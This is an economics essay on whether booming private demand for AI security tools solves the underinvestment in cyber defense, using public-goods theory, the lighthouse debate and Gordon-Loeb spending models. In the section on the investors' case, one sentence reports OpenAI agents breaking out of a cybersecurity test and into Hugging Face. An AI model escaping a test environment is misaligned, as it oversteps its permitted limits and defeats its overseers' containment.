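# Does booming private demand for AI security tools answer the worry about underinvestment in defense?

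## What the underinvestment worry says and how spending figures bear on it

AI-enabled defense is any use of artificial intelligence to prevent, detect or repair harm. In computer security, it includes spotting unusual network traffic, separating malicious files from harmless ones, and searching software for vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker can use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unreported vulnerabilities, foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The report's examples outside computing include early detection of biological threats and faster research on medical countermeasures.

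Calls for more defense have grown because attackers have the same technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes developing AI systems that specialize in defensive uses. Virtualization Review's *AI's Double Warning* (2026) reported that 154 organizations called for a global surge in cyber defense in an August 2026 open letter that OpenAI hosted.

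The underinvestment worry is that society will spend too little on defense because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this reason for expecting too little spending on resilience, society's capacity to resist and recover from harm. Yet companies are buying more AI security tools, and investors are funding the firms that sell them. Some observers conclude that the market is already addressing the problem. Others reply that this spending protects paying customers but does not reduce the largest risks.

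### Two kinds of AI security tools

The phrase "AI security tools" covers both products that use AI to protect computers and products that protect AI systems. A program that reads network logs and flags a likely intruder is an example of the first kind. The second kind includes a filter that stops employees from pasting customer records into a chatbot, though the filter need not contain any AI. A December 2025 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes widely used security guidelines, also treats "securing AI systems" and "conducting AI-enabled cyber defense" as separate areas of work.

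Market figures often cover only one side of that distinction. Gartner (2026), a research company that sells market forecasts, puts spending on "securing AI" at about $2.8 billion in 2026 and almost $4.8 billion in 2027. Tarre (2026) explains in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* that this category leaves out security products that use AI to detect or respond to threats.

Demand for products that protect AI systems is rising partly because companies are using more AI and so have more to protect. A Gartner analyst expects the need for protection to grow as businesses expand their AI projects. A company that adopts ten AI agents and buys a product to guard them may spend more on security and still be no safer at the end of the year than it was at the start.

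### Private, club and public goods

Whether private buyers will pay for a defense depends a good deal on who can use it. Economists sort goods by whether they are excludable and whether they are rivalrous. A good is excludable if its provider can withhold it from people who don't pay, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for everyone else.

A private good is both excludable and rivalrous. A security analyst's working hours are an example, since an hour spent on one company's alerts can't be spent on another's.

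A club good is excludable, but members can share it without using it up. One example is a subscription list of the internet addresses that attackers are currently using. The seller can cut off anyone who stops paying, but adding a subscriber doesn't leave less for the others.

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and using it does not deplete it. One example is a patch (a change that repairs a flaw) for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change without paying. Once the patch is released, every user can install it, including competitors of whoever paid for the work.

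Some things that matter for security fall outside these categories. Maintainers, who review changes to open-source projects and fix their flaws, are often unpaid. Their attention is rivalrous, since time spent on one bug report can't be spent on another, but a project that accepts reports from anyone cannot easily ration that attention by price. Maintainers' attention therefore resembles a fish stock, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives as an example of a common resource.

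Technology and producers' choices can also change which category a good falls into. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until encryption let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, uses the textbook itself as an example, since its publishers could charge for access but choose not to. A security company that finds a flaw in open-source software faces a similar decision. It can send the repair to the project, or sell its customers a filter that blocks attacks on the flaw and leave everyone else exposed.

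Classifying the whole field as one type of good is therefore a mistake. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) treats cybersecurity in general as a public good and concludes that markets will supply too little of it. That conclusion follows for the open-source patch but not for the analyst's hours, which companies have every reason to buy for themselves.

Private purchases can still benefit or harm people outside the transaction. Economists call these effects externalities, or spillovers. A company that cleans up an infected server also protects the strangers that server was attacking, while a company that neglects its server harms them and may never hear about it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a large group of "trailing-edge organizations" that do not effectively take account of the risk from attackers. It suggests that governments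 either lower the cost of defense for these organizations or make them bear the costs that their poor defenses create for society. All public goods produce spillovers, but many ordinary private goods do too, so a boom in private tools could in principle do outsiders a lot of good.

### Underinvestment at the margin

Underinvestment means spending so low that one more dollar would bring society more than a dollar of benefit. Total spending is a poor guide to how much benefit the next dollar would bring. One field might receive $1 million and have nothing useful left to buy, while another receives $100 million and still has cheap, valuable work to fund.

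Comparisons between totals have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes known investments in resilience as small compared with the $33.9 billion of private money invested in generative AI in 2024. They may well be too small, but nobody has established the right proportion. The resilience total also depends heavily on what is counted. The OpenAI Foundation alone has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience.

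The theoretical case for expecting a shortfall is firmer. A self-interested buyer keeps spending until the next dollar returns only a dollar to the buyer, without counting benefits to others. If those benefits are large, the buyer spends less than would be best for society.

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out where spending on a public good ought to stop in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), building on Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years. In its simplest form the condition is:

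MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, or what one more unit of the good is worth to that person. The list covers all n people who benefit, and MC is the marginal cost, or what that extra unit costs to produce. The formula means that society should keep adding to a public good until the last dollar spent brings everyone combined one dollar of benefit. The benefits are added together because everyone uses the same unit. James Buchanan's 1968 chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* uses bread to show why this doesn't happen with a private good: other people place no value on the loaf you eat, so the sum is just your own benefit and the ordinary market rule applies.

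The cost of raising the money is one limit on how far the condition can guide policy. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, notes that the condition holds as stated only if taxes do not distort people's decisions. Where they do, the benefits of a public project must exceed its direct cost by some margin for the project to be worthwhile.

The other is that nobody can observe the benefits directly. People who expect to enjoy a public good whether or not they pay have reason to understate its value to them and let others pay, which economists call free riding. In *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's theory, Hammond points out that Samuelson showed why markets and voluntary contributions both fail to find the right amount of a public good, but not what would work instead. When a company buys a security tool, the sale shows that the tool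 was worth at least its price to that company. There is no such record for a repair that thousands of companies want but none has ordered. Sales data therefore cover excludable defenses well but include almost nothing about shared ones.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 firms all rely on the same piece of open-source software. Each can buy a security tool for $100,000 that will save it $150,000 in losses. If every firm buys one, together they spend $100 million and avoid $150 million in losses, and both the firms and the vendor benefit.

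The shared software also has a flaw that would cost $1 million to repair. The repair would save each firm another $5,000, or $5 million in total. Each dollar spent on the repair would return $5, compared with $1.50 for each dollar spent on the tool. But a firm that paid for the whole repair itself would spend $1 million to save $5,000.

| | Security tool | Shared repair |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $100 million | $1 million |
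| Total benefit | $150 million | $5 million |
| Cost to a firm acting alone | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Benefit to that firm | $150,000 | $5,000 |
| Does a firm acting alone pay? | Yes | No |

If the firms split the cost of the repair at $1,000 each, each would come out $4,000 ahead. But a firm would do better still if it contributed nothing and the other 999 covered its share, at about a dollar more apiece. If enough firms reason this way, the repair does not happen. If each firm now buys a second tool on the same terms, sales double to $200 million, but unless the new tool also blocks attacks on the flaw, the repair remains as worthwhile as before and still has no funding.

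The optimists could still be right. The example assumes that all firms have the same stake, but a company with more than 200 times the typical stake would save over $1 million and would pay for the whole repair out of self-interest, even if the other 999 paid nothing. Firms also organize, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats the fact that people produce public goods without coercion as something to explain. The tool might also prevent some of the losses that the repair would prevent. If it blocked 80 percent of the attacks that use the flaw, the repair would save each firm only $1,000 more, or $1 million in total, which equals its cost. If the tool blocked more than that, leaving the flaw alone would make sense, at least if every user of the software had the tool, but a school or clinic that could not afford it would still be exposed.

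How common each of these situations is in practice is an empirical matter, and the example cannot settle it.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who cite the security boom, and people who dismiss it, often have different questions in mind.

Rising sales of AI security products do not guarantee that total spending on defense grows, because a company may pay for them by cutting something else. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reports research by the firm IANS that found AI dominated new spending in security budgets in 2026 while overall funding stayed flat. According to the Software Strategies Blog, Gartner's category of "AI-amplified security" consists largely of existing budgets moving toward products with AI built in. Flat budgets are not necessarily bad news, because spending measures what goes into defense and not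 how much protection results. If AI halves the cost of finding a flaw, the same money finds twice as many.

Total spending on security does not show how much reaches shared infrastructure, meaning the software, databases and services that many organizations depend on and none of them owns alone. This infrastructure could go without funding even while total spending soared, or gain funding while the total stayed flat if companies moved money toward it. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) conjectures that private defense may attract too much money while shared detection of threats attracts too little.

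Private spending may not be enough where the worst losses could arise. Well-maintained shared software would not protect anyone from an engineered pathogen, and a company deciding how much to spend on security has little reason to count the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. AI developers face a similar problem. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), robustness requires firms to slow down, narrow a product's release or pay for standby capacity, while the benefits spread across society.

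For evidence to count for or against either side, each has to commit to something that it would be surprised not to see.

| Question | If private demand answers the worry | If defense stays underfunded despite the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Does total spending grow? | AI tools bring in new money, or the same budgets buy measurably more protection | Sales may rise quickly, with or without growth in the total |
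| Does it reach what everyone shares? | Companies pay for repairs to shared software, and its known flaws get patches faster as tool sales rise | AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, and cheap, valuable repairs wait for money |
| Is it enough where the worst losses could arise? | Customers or insurers pay for defenses against catastrophe at a scale that matches the danger | Those defenses depend on governments and donors, and fall short of the danger even so |

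Tool sales could grow quickly whether or not the underinvestment worry is right, so their growth doesn't settle the question. A single damaging attack on shared software is also weak evidence, because some attacks would succeed even at the right level of spending, since preventing all of them would cost more than it saved. It would be much stronger evidence for the worry if nobody paid for a known, inexpensive repair that would have prevented large losses. If companies consistently paid for such repairs before anything went wrong, that would be evidence against it.

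If governments and donors fund the work that customers don't pay for, society as a whole may be spending enough on defense. Private demand would then be only part of the answer to the worry about underinvestment.

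## The case that private demand answers the worry

Investors in security companies make some of the most confident arguments that the market will supply enough defense, and economists who favor private provision have developed much of the supporting theory. The investors and the vendors they fund profit if demand keeps rising, so their forecasts deserve some caution, but their reasoning could still be right. The investors expect attacks to make customers spend more on security, the extra sales to fund research, and the results to reach people who could never have paid for that research themselves.

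### From visible attacks to cheaper tools

When an attack makes the news, companies become willing to pay more to avoid the next one. Zhang and Colby (2026) make a version of this argument in *The New Security Agenda*, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October 2026. They start with the OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test that summer and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They add that companies now give their own AI agents access to documents, source code and live systems, which leaves more to protect. They write that budgets are rising in response, and 87 percent of the 100 security chiefs they surveyed expected to spend more.

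A year earlier, another investor, Lightspeed Venture Partners, found similar concern when it surveyed 200 chief security officers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *AI is the common threat—and the secret sauce—for security startups* (Oreskovic, 2025) reports that three-quarters had experienced an AI-related security incident in the past year or suspected that they had. Because the figure includes suspected incidents, it measures worry better than damage, but worry is enough to make companies buy security tools.

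Vendors offer these buyers both kinds of AI security tools. Oreskovic describes 7AI and Dropzone AI, which use AI agents to handle routine alerts, and WitnessAI and Zenity, which protect the AI tools that employees use. Automation sells well partly because many organizations struggle to fill security jobs. Guru Chahal, a partner at Lightspeed, points out that attackers respond whenever defenders improve. That gives vendors a reason to keep inventing, although customers may end up no safer.

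Customers' payments can fund research that is expensive to do once but much cheaper to reuse. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example spent $60 million of its $100 million in sales on developing the tool and spends $10,000 serving each customer. A clinic with $12,000 to spend could not have paid for the research, but the vendor still gains $2,000 by selling it the tool at that price. The clinic gets a product that would not exist without the larger buyers.

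This works only if the vendor can keep the larger firms from buying at the clinic's price, perhaps by restricting the cheap version to small organizations. *The lightship in economics* (Candela and Geloso, 2018) cites the economist Harold Demsetz's 1970 argument that such pricing is compatible with competition. If suppliers can exclude people who don't pay, they can charge each group according to what it is willing to pay, even for a good that everyone shares.

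There is less evidence that the benefits reach people who pay nothing. Zhang and Colby's best example is PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. Researchers working through an OpenAI initiative helped find critical flaws in it that were more than a decade old, and websites that had never bought anything from OpenAI could benefit. But OpenAI sells general-purpose AI, so the example doesn't show that sales of security tools paid for the search, or that a company without OpenAI's resources would do the same.

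### A user large enough to pay alone

Olson (1965) pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a member of a group will pay for a shared good, despite free riders, if that member gains more from it than its total cost.

Suppose a cloud company uses the same open-source software as the 1,000 firms, on so many machines that the $1 million repair would save it $2 million. It pays for the repair and comes out $1 million ahead. The other firms save $5 million between them without contributing, but their free riding doesn't prevent the repair, and nobody has to negotiate or collect money.

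If thousands of businesses move their computing to a few cloud companies, losses that used to fall on many small users may fall partly on those companies, which then have a reason to prevent them. This is probably the optimists' best theoretical point about shared software. Zeckhauser (2015), recalling work with Olson on NATO, describes the same pattern among countries. Other things being equal, a member twice as big gets twice the benefit from an extra unit of shared defense, so the biggest member contributes more than its share.

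The trouble is that a large user stops paying at the level that suits itself. Suppose the software has three flaws, each of which would cost $1 million to repair:

| | Saves the cloud company | Saves the other 1,000 firms | Total saving | Would the cloud company pay alone? | Is the repair worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million | Yes | Yes |
| Flaw B | $800,000 | $2 million | $2.8 million | No | Yes |
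| Flaw C | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | No | No |

The cloud company repairs flaw A but not flaw B, even though repairing B would return $2.80 for each dollar spent. The company receives two-sevenths of the benefit from every repair, so it pays only for work that returns at least $3.50 per dollar to everyone combined. More generally, a user that receives a share *s* of the benefit will pay for work that returns at least 1/*s* dollars per dollar. A user with half the benefit stops when the return falls to $2, and one with 90 percent stops at about $1.11. Under Samuelson's condition, society should continue until the return falls to $1.

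The remaining gap may be easier to close than the original one. If the cloud company put $700,000 toward flaw B, each of the other firms would need to contribute only $300 to save $2,000, though someone would still have to collect the money.

Several large users can make things worse. Two cloud companies that would each save $2 million might each wait for the other to pay. If three companies would each save $400,000, none would pay alone, though together they would save $1.2 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a subgroup like this has a collective action problem of its own. Its members can't punish the free riders outside it by refusing to pay, because they would lose the benefit too.

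### Companies that profit from better free software

A company may also pay to develop open-source software it barely uses, because it sells something that people use with that software. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) gives the example of Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, a free operating system. Red Hat earns more if Linux succeeds, so it has a reason to assign some of its programmers to the project. Intel would also gain if Linux replaced Windows on personal computers, since a free operating system would raise demand for its chips.

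The same motive can lead a company to pay for security. Imagine a company that earns a profit of $30 million a year supporting the software in the example. If it expects the unrepaired flaw to drive away customers who account for 5 percent of that profit, it expects to lose $1.5 million in a year and will pay $1 million for the repair. Protecting its own sales is reason enough to pay, even if it can't capture what the repair is worth to all 1,000 firms.

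Investors evidently see a business in making open-source software safer. Oreskovic reports that Chainguard, a start-up that focuses on vulnerabilities in such software, raised $280 million in October 2025. The investment is good evidence that customers will pay for this work, but it is little help in judging how many of the repairs reach everyone else.

Sometimes a company gives away code that it wrote for itself. Hewlett-Packard released a software tool to help programmers adapt Linux to its processors, a strategy that Lerner and Tirole compare to giving away a razor to sell the blades. They argue that such a release pays off only if it raises profits on a related product by more than the company could have earned by selling the code. Companies are most tempted to do this when they are too small to compete in the market for that code or are falling behind in it. Whether software gets this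 kind of help therefore depends on a company's commercial position, which may have little to do with how many people rely on the software.

Lerner and Tirole expected free riding to limit company support for open source, but they thought a consortium of the main beneficiaries could reduce the problem.

Lerner and Tirole also studied only four projects (Apache, Linux, Perl and Sendmail), and they warned that the sample was small and consisted of successes. Even a large company's involvement did not guarantee help from outsiders. When Netscape released part of its browser's code in 1998, outside developers posted only about two dozen contributions in the first year. The code was hard to work on in separate pieces, and Netscape's licensing terms made programmers suspicious. Lerner and Tirole also found that programmers are easier to attract when a project offers interesting problems, so it may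 be harder to attract them to the routine upkeep of old software.

### The lighthouse dispute

Economists have long argued about whether private suppliers can provide public goods, and their favorite example is the lighthouse. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one out of self-interest unless a state levy rewarded the builder, because nobody could make passing ships pay a toll. Samuelson used the same example in his textbook. Coase (1974) complained in *The Lighthouse in Economics* that none of these economists had studied how lighthouses were actually funded, and he examined the British records.

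Trinity House was the main lighthouse authority in England and Wales. Between 1610 and 1675 it built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten. By 1820, private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses in existence. A would-be builder gave the Crown a petition from shipowners who said they were willing to pay for the light, and the Crown granted a patent to build the lighthouse and charge tolls. Agents collected the tolls in port, based on each ship's size and the lights it had passed.

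Some of these ventures were dangerous. Henry Winstanley built a lighthouse on the Eddystone Rocks, 14 miles off Plymouth, at a cost of £8,000. It had brought in £4,000 when a storm swept it away in 1703, killing Winstanley. Two other men finished a replacement in 1709. Other owners did very well. After Parliament decided in 1836 to bring all of England's lighthouses under Trinity House, the owners of the Skerries lighthouse received £445,000 for it.

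Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide a lighthouse service, with the government's role limited to establishing and enforcing property rights. Charging ships in port, where they had to stop anyway, made this possible. A company that sells support for free software does something similar when it spends part of the fee on fixing the software.

Samuelson also objected to tolls even where they are easy to collect. Letting one more ship use the light costs nothing, so if the toll keeps a ship away, society loses the value of that voyage and saves nothing. Coase replied that the tolls were too small to matter much. In 1971–72 they came to £8.9 million, about 0.6 percent of the roughly £1.4 billion it cost to run the ships that traded with the United Kingdom. He added that shipowners who paid for the lights closely watched how the money was spent, and that taxpayer funding would weaken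 this check. Security customers might watch their vendors just as closely. But a $100,000 tool is a much bigger obstacle to a clinic than a 0.6 percent toll was to a shipowner, so Samuelson's objection is stronger here unless vendors charge small users much less.

Later researchers challenged Coase's description of the lighthouses as private. Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, found that the government played a much larger role than Coase suggested. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, disputed the claim that England had a relatively efficient, privately financed system. Candela and Geloso, who favor private provision, acknowledge much of this evidence. The Crown set the tolls, made shipowners pay them and could fine or imprison those who refused. Patents also prohibited competing lighthouses within a certain distance.

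Coase had mentioned the patents and the customs officials who often collected the tolls, so the disagreement is partly over what to call "private." Klein (2006) sensibly argues in *Was Coase Right About the Lighthouse?* that Coase showed user fees can pay for a public good in place of general taxes, but that the fees were compulsory and the government enforced them. The closest equivalent for shared software would be a compulsory charge on the companies that use it, with private firms doing the repairs. Selling more security tools doesn't create a charge like that.

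Candela and Geloso think a better example is the lightship, a ship that carries a warning light where nobody can build a lighthouse. In 1731 David Avery and Robert Hamblin anchored one at the Nore, a sandbank in the Thames estuary. Their patent covered the invention but gave them no power to make anyone pay. They charged sixpence a voyage for ships under 100 tons and up to three times that for larger ones, and asked shipowners to sign up in advance at coffeehouses around London. Trinity House objected that the scheme infringed its privileges, and the Crown revoked the patent in 1732.

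Candela and Geloso estimate that Avery and Hamblin could have made a profit by collecting about half of what the ships owed. Candela and Geloso reconstructed that figure from traffic and likely costs, and the business ran only briefly without interference, so it is uncertain how many shipowners would have kept paying. Still, the example supports the optimists' case better than the lighthouses do, because Avery and Hamblin relied on voluntary payments.

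Advance payment could also work for software. A company could offer to repair the flaw in the example only after receiving $1 million in pledges. The repair would not exist until then, so the firms could not simply wait and use it. The company would need only 500 of the 1,000 firms to pledge $2,000 each, and each of those would still come out $3,000 ahead. But a firm that expected 500 others to pledge would be better off keeping its money, and the scheme fails if too many firms expect that.

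### Real markets and real governments

Even if the market leaves some worthwhile repairs undone, a government wouldn't necessarily do better. Demsetz made this point in a 1969 essay criticizing Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow argued that private enterprise would invest too little in invention, and that the best allocation would require funding from the government or some other agency not governed by profit and loss. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a chapter published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out Demsetz's reply that examining only the market can't show whether the government would improve on it.

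Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for the mistake of comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one. This can lead people to assume that the alternative works as intended, forget that switching to it costs something, and ignore ordinary human behavior such as caution about risk. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth, and Demsetz observed that nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason.

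An unrepaired flaw can be like that ore. The original $1 million repair would save the 1,000 firms $5 million, but if finding the firms, agreeing on shares and collecting the money cost more than $4 million, the effort would lose money. The $5 million saving alone therefore doesn't justify organizing the repair. Justifying it also requires proposing a way to pay for it and counting the cost of running that arrangement.

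This warning does not show that the market supplies enough defense. Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), a sympathetic blog post, quotes Demsetz conceding that an arrangement better than the existing insurance market "may well" exist, and objecting only that Arrow had not shown this. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) also cautions that the argument doesn't imply all policies will turn out badly.

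Demsetz's criticism of the nirvana approach also applies to people who don't want government funding. Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz's own earlier paper on property rights was a perfect example of that approach. Optimists about private security spending make the same mistake if they compare today's slow government programs with a future market in which every good tool has become cheap and every large user has paid for repairs.

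A fair comparison would count both the waste in public funding and the gaps left by private demand. A public fund that wasted half its money would spend $2 million on the $1 million repair, and the firms would still save $5 million. If the fund took so long to choose a project that attackers used the flaw first, the firms might save very little. And if the cloud company would have paid for the repair anyway, the fund's money would do more good on flaw B.

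## The case that spending can boom while defense stays underfunded

People who worry about underinvestment can accept most of what the optimists say about demand. They object that buyers spend to reduce their own losses, so spending can grow quickly while losses to other people also grow.

### Who guards a system and who suffers when it fails

A puzzle about cash machines helped start the economic study of computer security. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a card transaction unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and that customers who complained were mistaken or lying. British banks still spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud, even though avoiding refunds should have saved them money (Anderson and Moore, 2006, *The Economics of Information Security*).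 British bank staff probably became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

Anderson and Moore argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, especially when the person guarding a system isn't the one who suffers if it fails. They compare the spillovers from insecure computers to air pollution. Around 2000, a typical virus used the computers it infected to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A consumer might have paid $20 to stop a virus from wiping a hard disk, but had little reason to pay that much to protect Microsoft.

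Buyers also struggle to tell good products from bad ones. Anderson and Moore use the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. If buyers can't tell them apart, they might offer the average, $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Soon only bad cars are for sale, at about $1,000. Software buyers face the same problem, so vendors have little reason to pay for security that customers can't see. AI security tools may be even harder to judge, since a year without a breach could mean the tool worked or nobody attacked. Trials and independent tests would help, but sales figures alone can't show that customers are choosing the tools that work.

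Some security companies benefit when people who aren't their customers remain vulnerable. Anderson and Moore describe two firms, iDefense and TippingPoint, that bought reports of previously unknown software flaws. They sent each report to the software's vendor and their own subscribers at the same time, so subscribers could adjust their defenses before anyone else. Such a firm could make its subscription more valuable by leaking flaws to attackers, who would then harm nonsubscribers. Even if no firm ever did this, a company that sells early protection has little reason to want everyone protected at once.

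The same paper also gives the optimists some support. Some internet security standards spread slowly because they help only if many others adopt them, but SSH, which secures remote logins, spread quickly because each firm that installed it benefited immediately. Private demand can protect a whole network when the first buyers benefit even if others haven't adopted the tool yet.

### How much a firm chooses to spend

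A simple model shows how large the gap between private and social interests could be. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. A basic version of their model uses this formula for the probability of a breach:

S(z) = v/(αz + 1)

Here z is the firm's spending, v is the probability of a breach if it spends nothing, S(z) is the probability once it has spent z, and α (alpha) measures how effective the spending is. Each additional dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. If α is 0.00001, spending $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, $200,000 cuts it to a third and $900,000 cuts it to a tenth.

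If a breach would cost the firm L, its expected loss before it spends anything is vL. A 50 percent chance of losing $2 million, for example, is an expected loss of $1 million. The firm wants the smallest possible total of spending and remaining expected loss:

z + vL/(αz + 1)

One more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)². The firm should stop when that saving falls to a dollar, which gives its best spending:

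z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

With an expected loss of $1 million, αvL is 10 and its square root is about 3.16, so the firm spends about $216,000. It still expects to lose about $316,000, but further protection would cost more than it saved. A firm with an expected loss of $100,000 or less would spend nothing, because even the first dollar spent on protection would reduce its expected loss by no more than a dollar.

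In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include harm to outsiders. Suppose customers, suppliers and strangers also face an expected loss of $9 million from a breach of the same firm. Total expected loss is then $10 million, and the best spending for everyone combined is $900,000 by the formula, the level at which Samuelson's condition holds. The firm still spends $216,000. Another dollar would save outsiders $9 but the firm only $1, so the firm has no reason to spend it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also warns that spillovers may lead private companies to underinvest even when they act rationally.

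AI could raise spending in this model by making attacks more damaging. If both the firm's losses and the outsiders' losses double, the firm's spending rises 61 percent to $347,000, which a vendor would call a boom. But the amount that would be best for everyone rises to $1.31 million, and the gap between the two grows from $684,000 to $967,000. The firm now spends 26 percent of the ideal amount, up from 24 percent, but the outsiders' remaining expected loss rises from $2.85 million to $4.02 million.

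AI could also make security tools more effective, in which case a fall in spending may be a good sign. If the tools become twice as effective (α doubles) and the losses from a breach stay at their original level, the firm spends only $174,000. Its remaining expected loss falls from $316,000 to $224,000, and outsiders are safer too.

| | Firm spends | Best for everyone | Firm's remaining expected loss | Outsiders' remaining expected loss |
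|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $216,000 | $900,000 | $316,000 | $2.85 million |
| Losses double | $347,000 | $1.31 million | $447,000 | $4.02 million |
| Tools twice as effective | $174,000 | $657,000 | $224,000 | $2.01 million |
| Both changes at once | $266,000 | $950,000 | $316,000 | $2.85 million |

If both changes happen at once, the firm spends 23 percent more than at the start, but everyone's remaining expected loss is unchanged. This may be the most realistic case, since attackers and defenders use much of the same technology.

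The firm's budget alone is a misleading measure of how well defense is going, because it is highest when losses double and lowest when tools improve. But rising sales can be good news. The small firm that spent nothing when its expected loss was $100,000 would spend about $21,000 if tools became twice as effective. A boom driven by such customers would mean that protection had become worth buying for organizations that previously went without it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know who is buying and what happens to losses, as well as the total amount spent.

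### How free riding depends on the kind of defense

In the model, a single firm's spending determines the risk, but security often depends on what many organizations do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that free riding on a public good depends on how people's contributions combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian 2004) applied the idea to computers. Security may depend on everyone's total effort, the weakest member's effort, or the best single effort.

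Anderson and Moore illustrate the difference with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, the outcome depends on the combined effort of all the citizens. If each family guards one stretch of the wall during a siege, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it. If two champions settle the dispute by single combat, the outcome depends only on the city's strongest knight.

Using AI agents to search shared software for flaws is close to a total-effort defense, because each company's search adds to what the others have found. In a hypothetical case, ten firms rely on the same software, each has an expected loss of $1 million, and the probability of a breach depends on their combined spending. Once the total reaches $216,000, no firm gains by adding to it, so spending stops there, although the best total for the group would be $900,000. With 100 firms, spending would still stop at $216,000,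 while the best total would rise to about $3.1 million. Varian also found that as more identical users join, the ideal effort grows but the actual effort stays the same.

When the firms differ, Varian's model predicts that the one with the most to gain per dollar of cost does all the searching. This is the large user from Olson's argument, but it may not be the firm that can search most cheaply. A bank with a great deal at stake might pay for the whole search even though an AI developer could do it for less. Society then gets too little searching and pays more than necessary for it.

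Incentives are different when a defense is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose ten companies let their AI agents into a shared database, and an attacker who takes over any one agent can steal everything. Spending more than the least careful company then gives no extra protection against this attack. If the companies are identical and each has an expected loss of $1 million, each is willing to spend $216,000 as long as the others do, which is also the best amount for the group. Varian found that identical members needn't underinvest in such a case, however many there are. But they need to trust one another, because a company that expects the others to spend nothing gains nothing by spending.

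If a clinic with an expected loss of only $100,000 replaces one of the ten companies, it spends nothing, which makes the other nine companies' spending on this threat worthless. They could solve the problem by paying for the clinic's protection. The best amount for the group is now about $202,000 per member. If the nine companies split the clinic's share, each would pay about $22,000 extra and be $444,000 better off. Even a single company that covered the clinic's whole cost would gain, provided the other eight protected themselves. Private money could therefore fix this weak link, but only if it went to the clinic. With hundreds of clinics on the network, the companies would find it much harder to identify them all and split the cost. This is consistent with Varian's finding that adding members makes a weakest-link system less reliable when their costs vary.

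Designing a repair with AI is often a best-shot defense, because everyone can install the best version and the other versions add nothing. A vaccine design that any laboratory can copy is similar. In Varian's model, one member does the work and the rest free ride, as they do when defense depends on total effort. If that member is one of the ten firms with $1 million at stake, it spends $216,000 on the repair, although spending $900,000 would be best for the group.

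Spending can also go wrong if each firm keeps its result to itself. Each of the ten firms then spends $216,000 developing its own version of the same repair. Together they spend $2.16 million, more than twice the $900,000 that would be best for a shared repair. Yet they still expect to lose $3.16 million, compared with $1 million if they shared a repair funded at the ideal level. Total spending is too high, but the shared defense is still underfunded. This is probably the worriers' best reply to anyone who cites the size of the market, because a boom in private tools could consist largely of companies paying separately for the same work.

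### Where the model could mislead

These numbers depend on assumptions, some of which favor the case that defense is underfunded. The $9 million loss to outsiders is invented. If outsiders stood to lose only $500,000, the amount of spending that is best for everyone would be $287,000, only $71,000 more than the firm already spends. The model shows how a large spillover would lead to underinvestment, but researchers have to measure the spillover separately for each kind of attack.

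The spillover can also change. Outsiders can protect themselves, for instance by keeping less of their data with the firm. If they cut their expected loss from $9 million to $3 million, the level of spending that is best for everyone falls to $532,000 and the gap shrinks by more than half. A court could also narrow the gap by making the firm pay for a third of the original $9 million. This would raise the firm's own expected loss to $4 million and its spending to $532,000, nearly two and a half times as much as before. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) examined legal cases to estimate how large such outside losses are and how far the legal system makes companies bear them. However, a firm's assets limit how much it can be made to pay.

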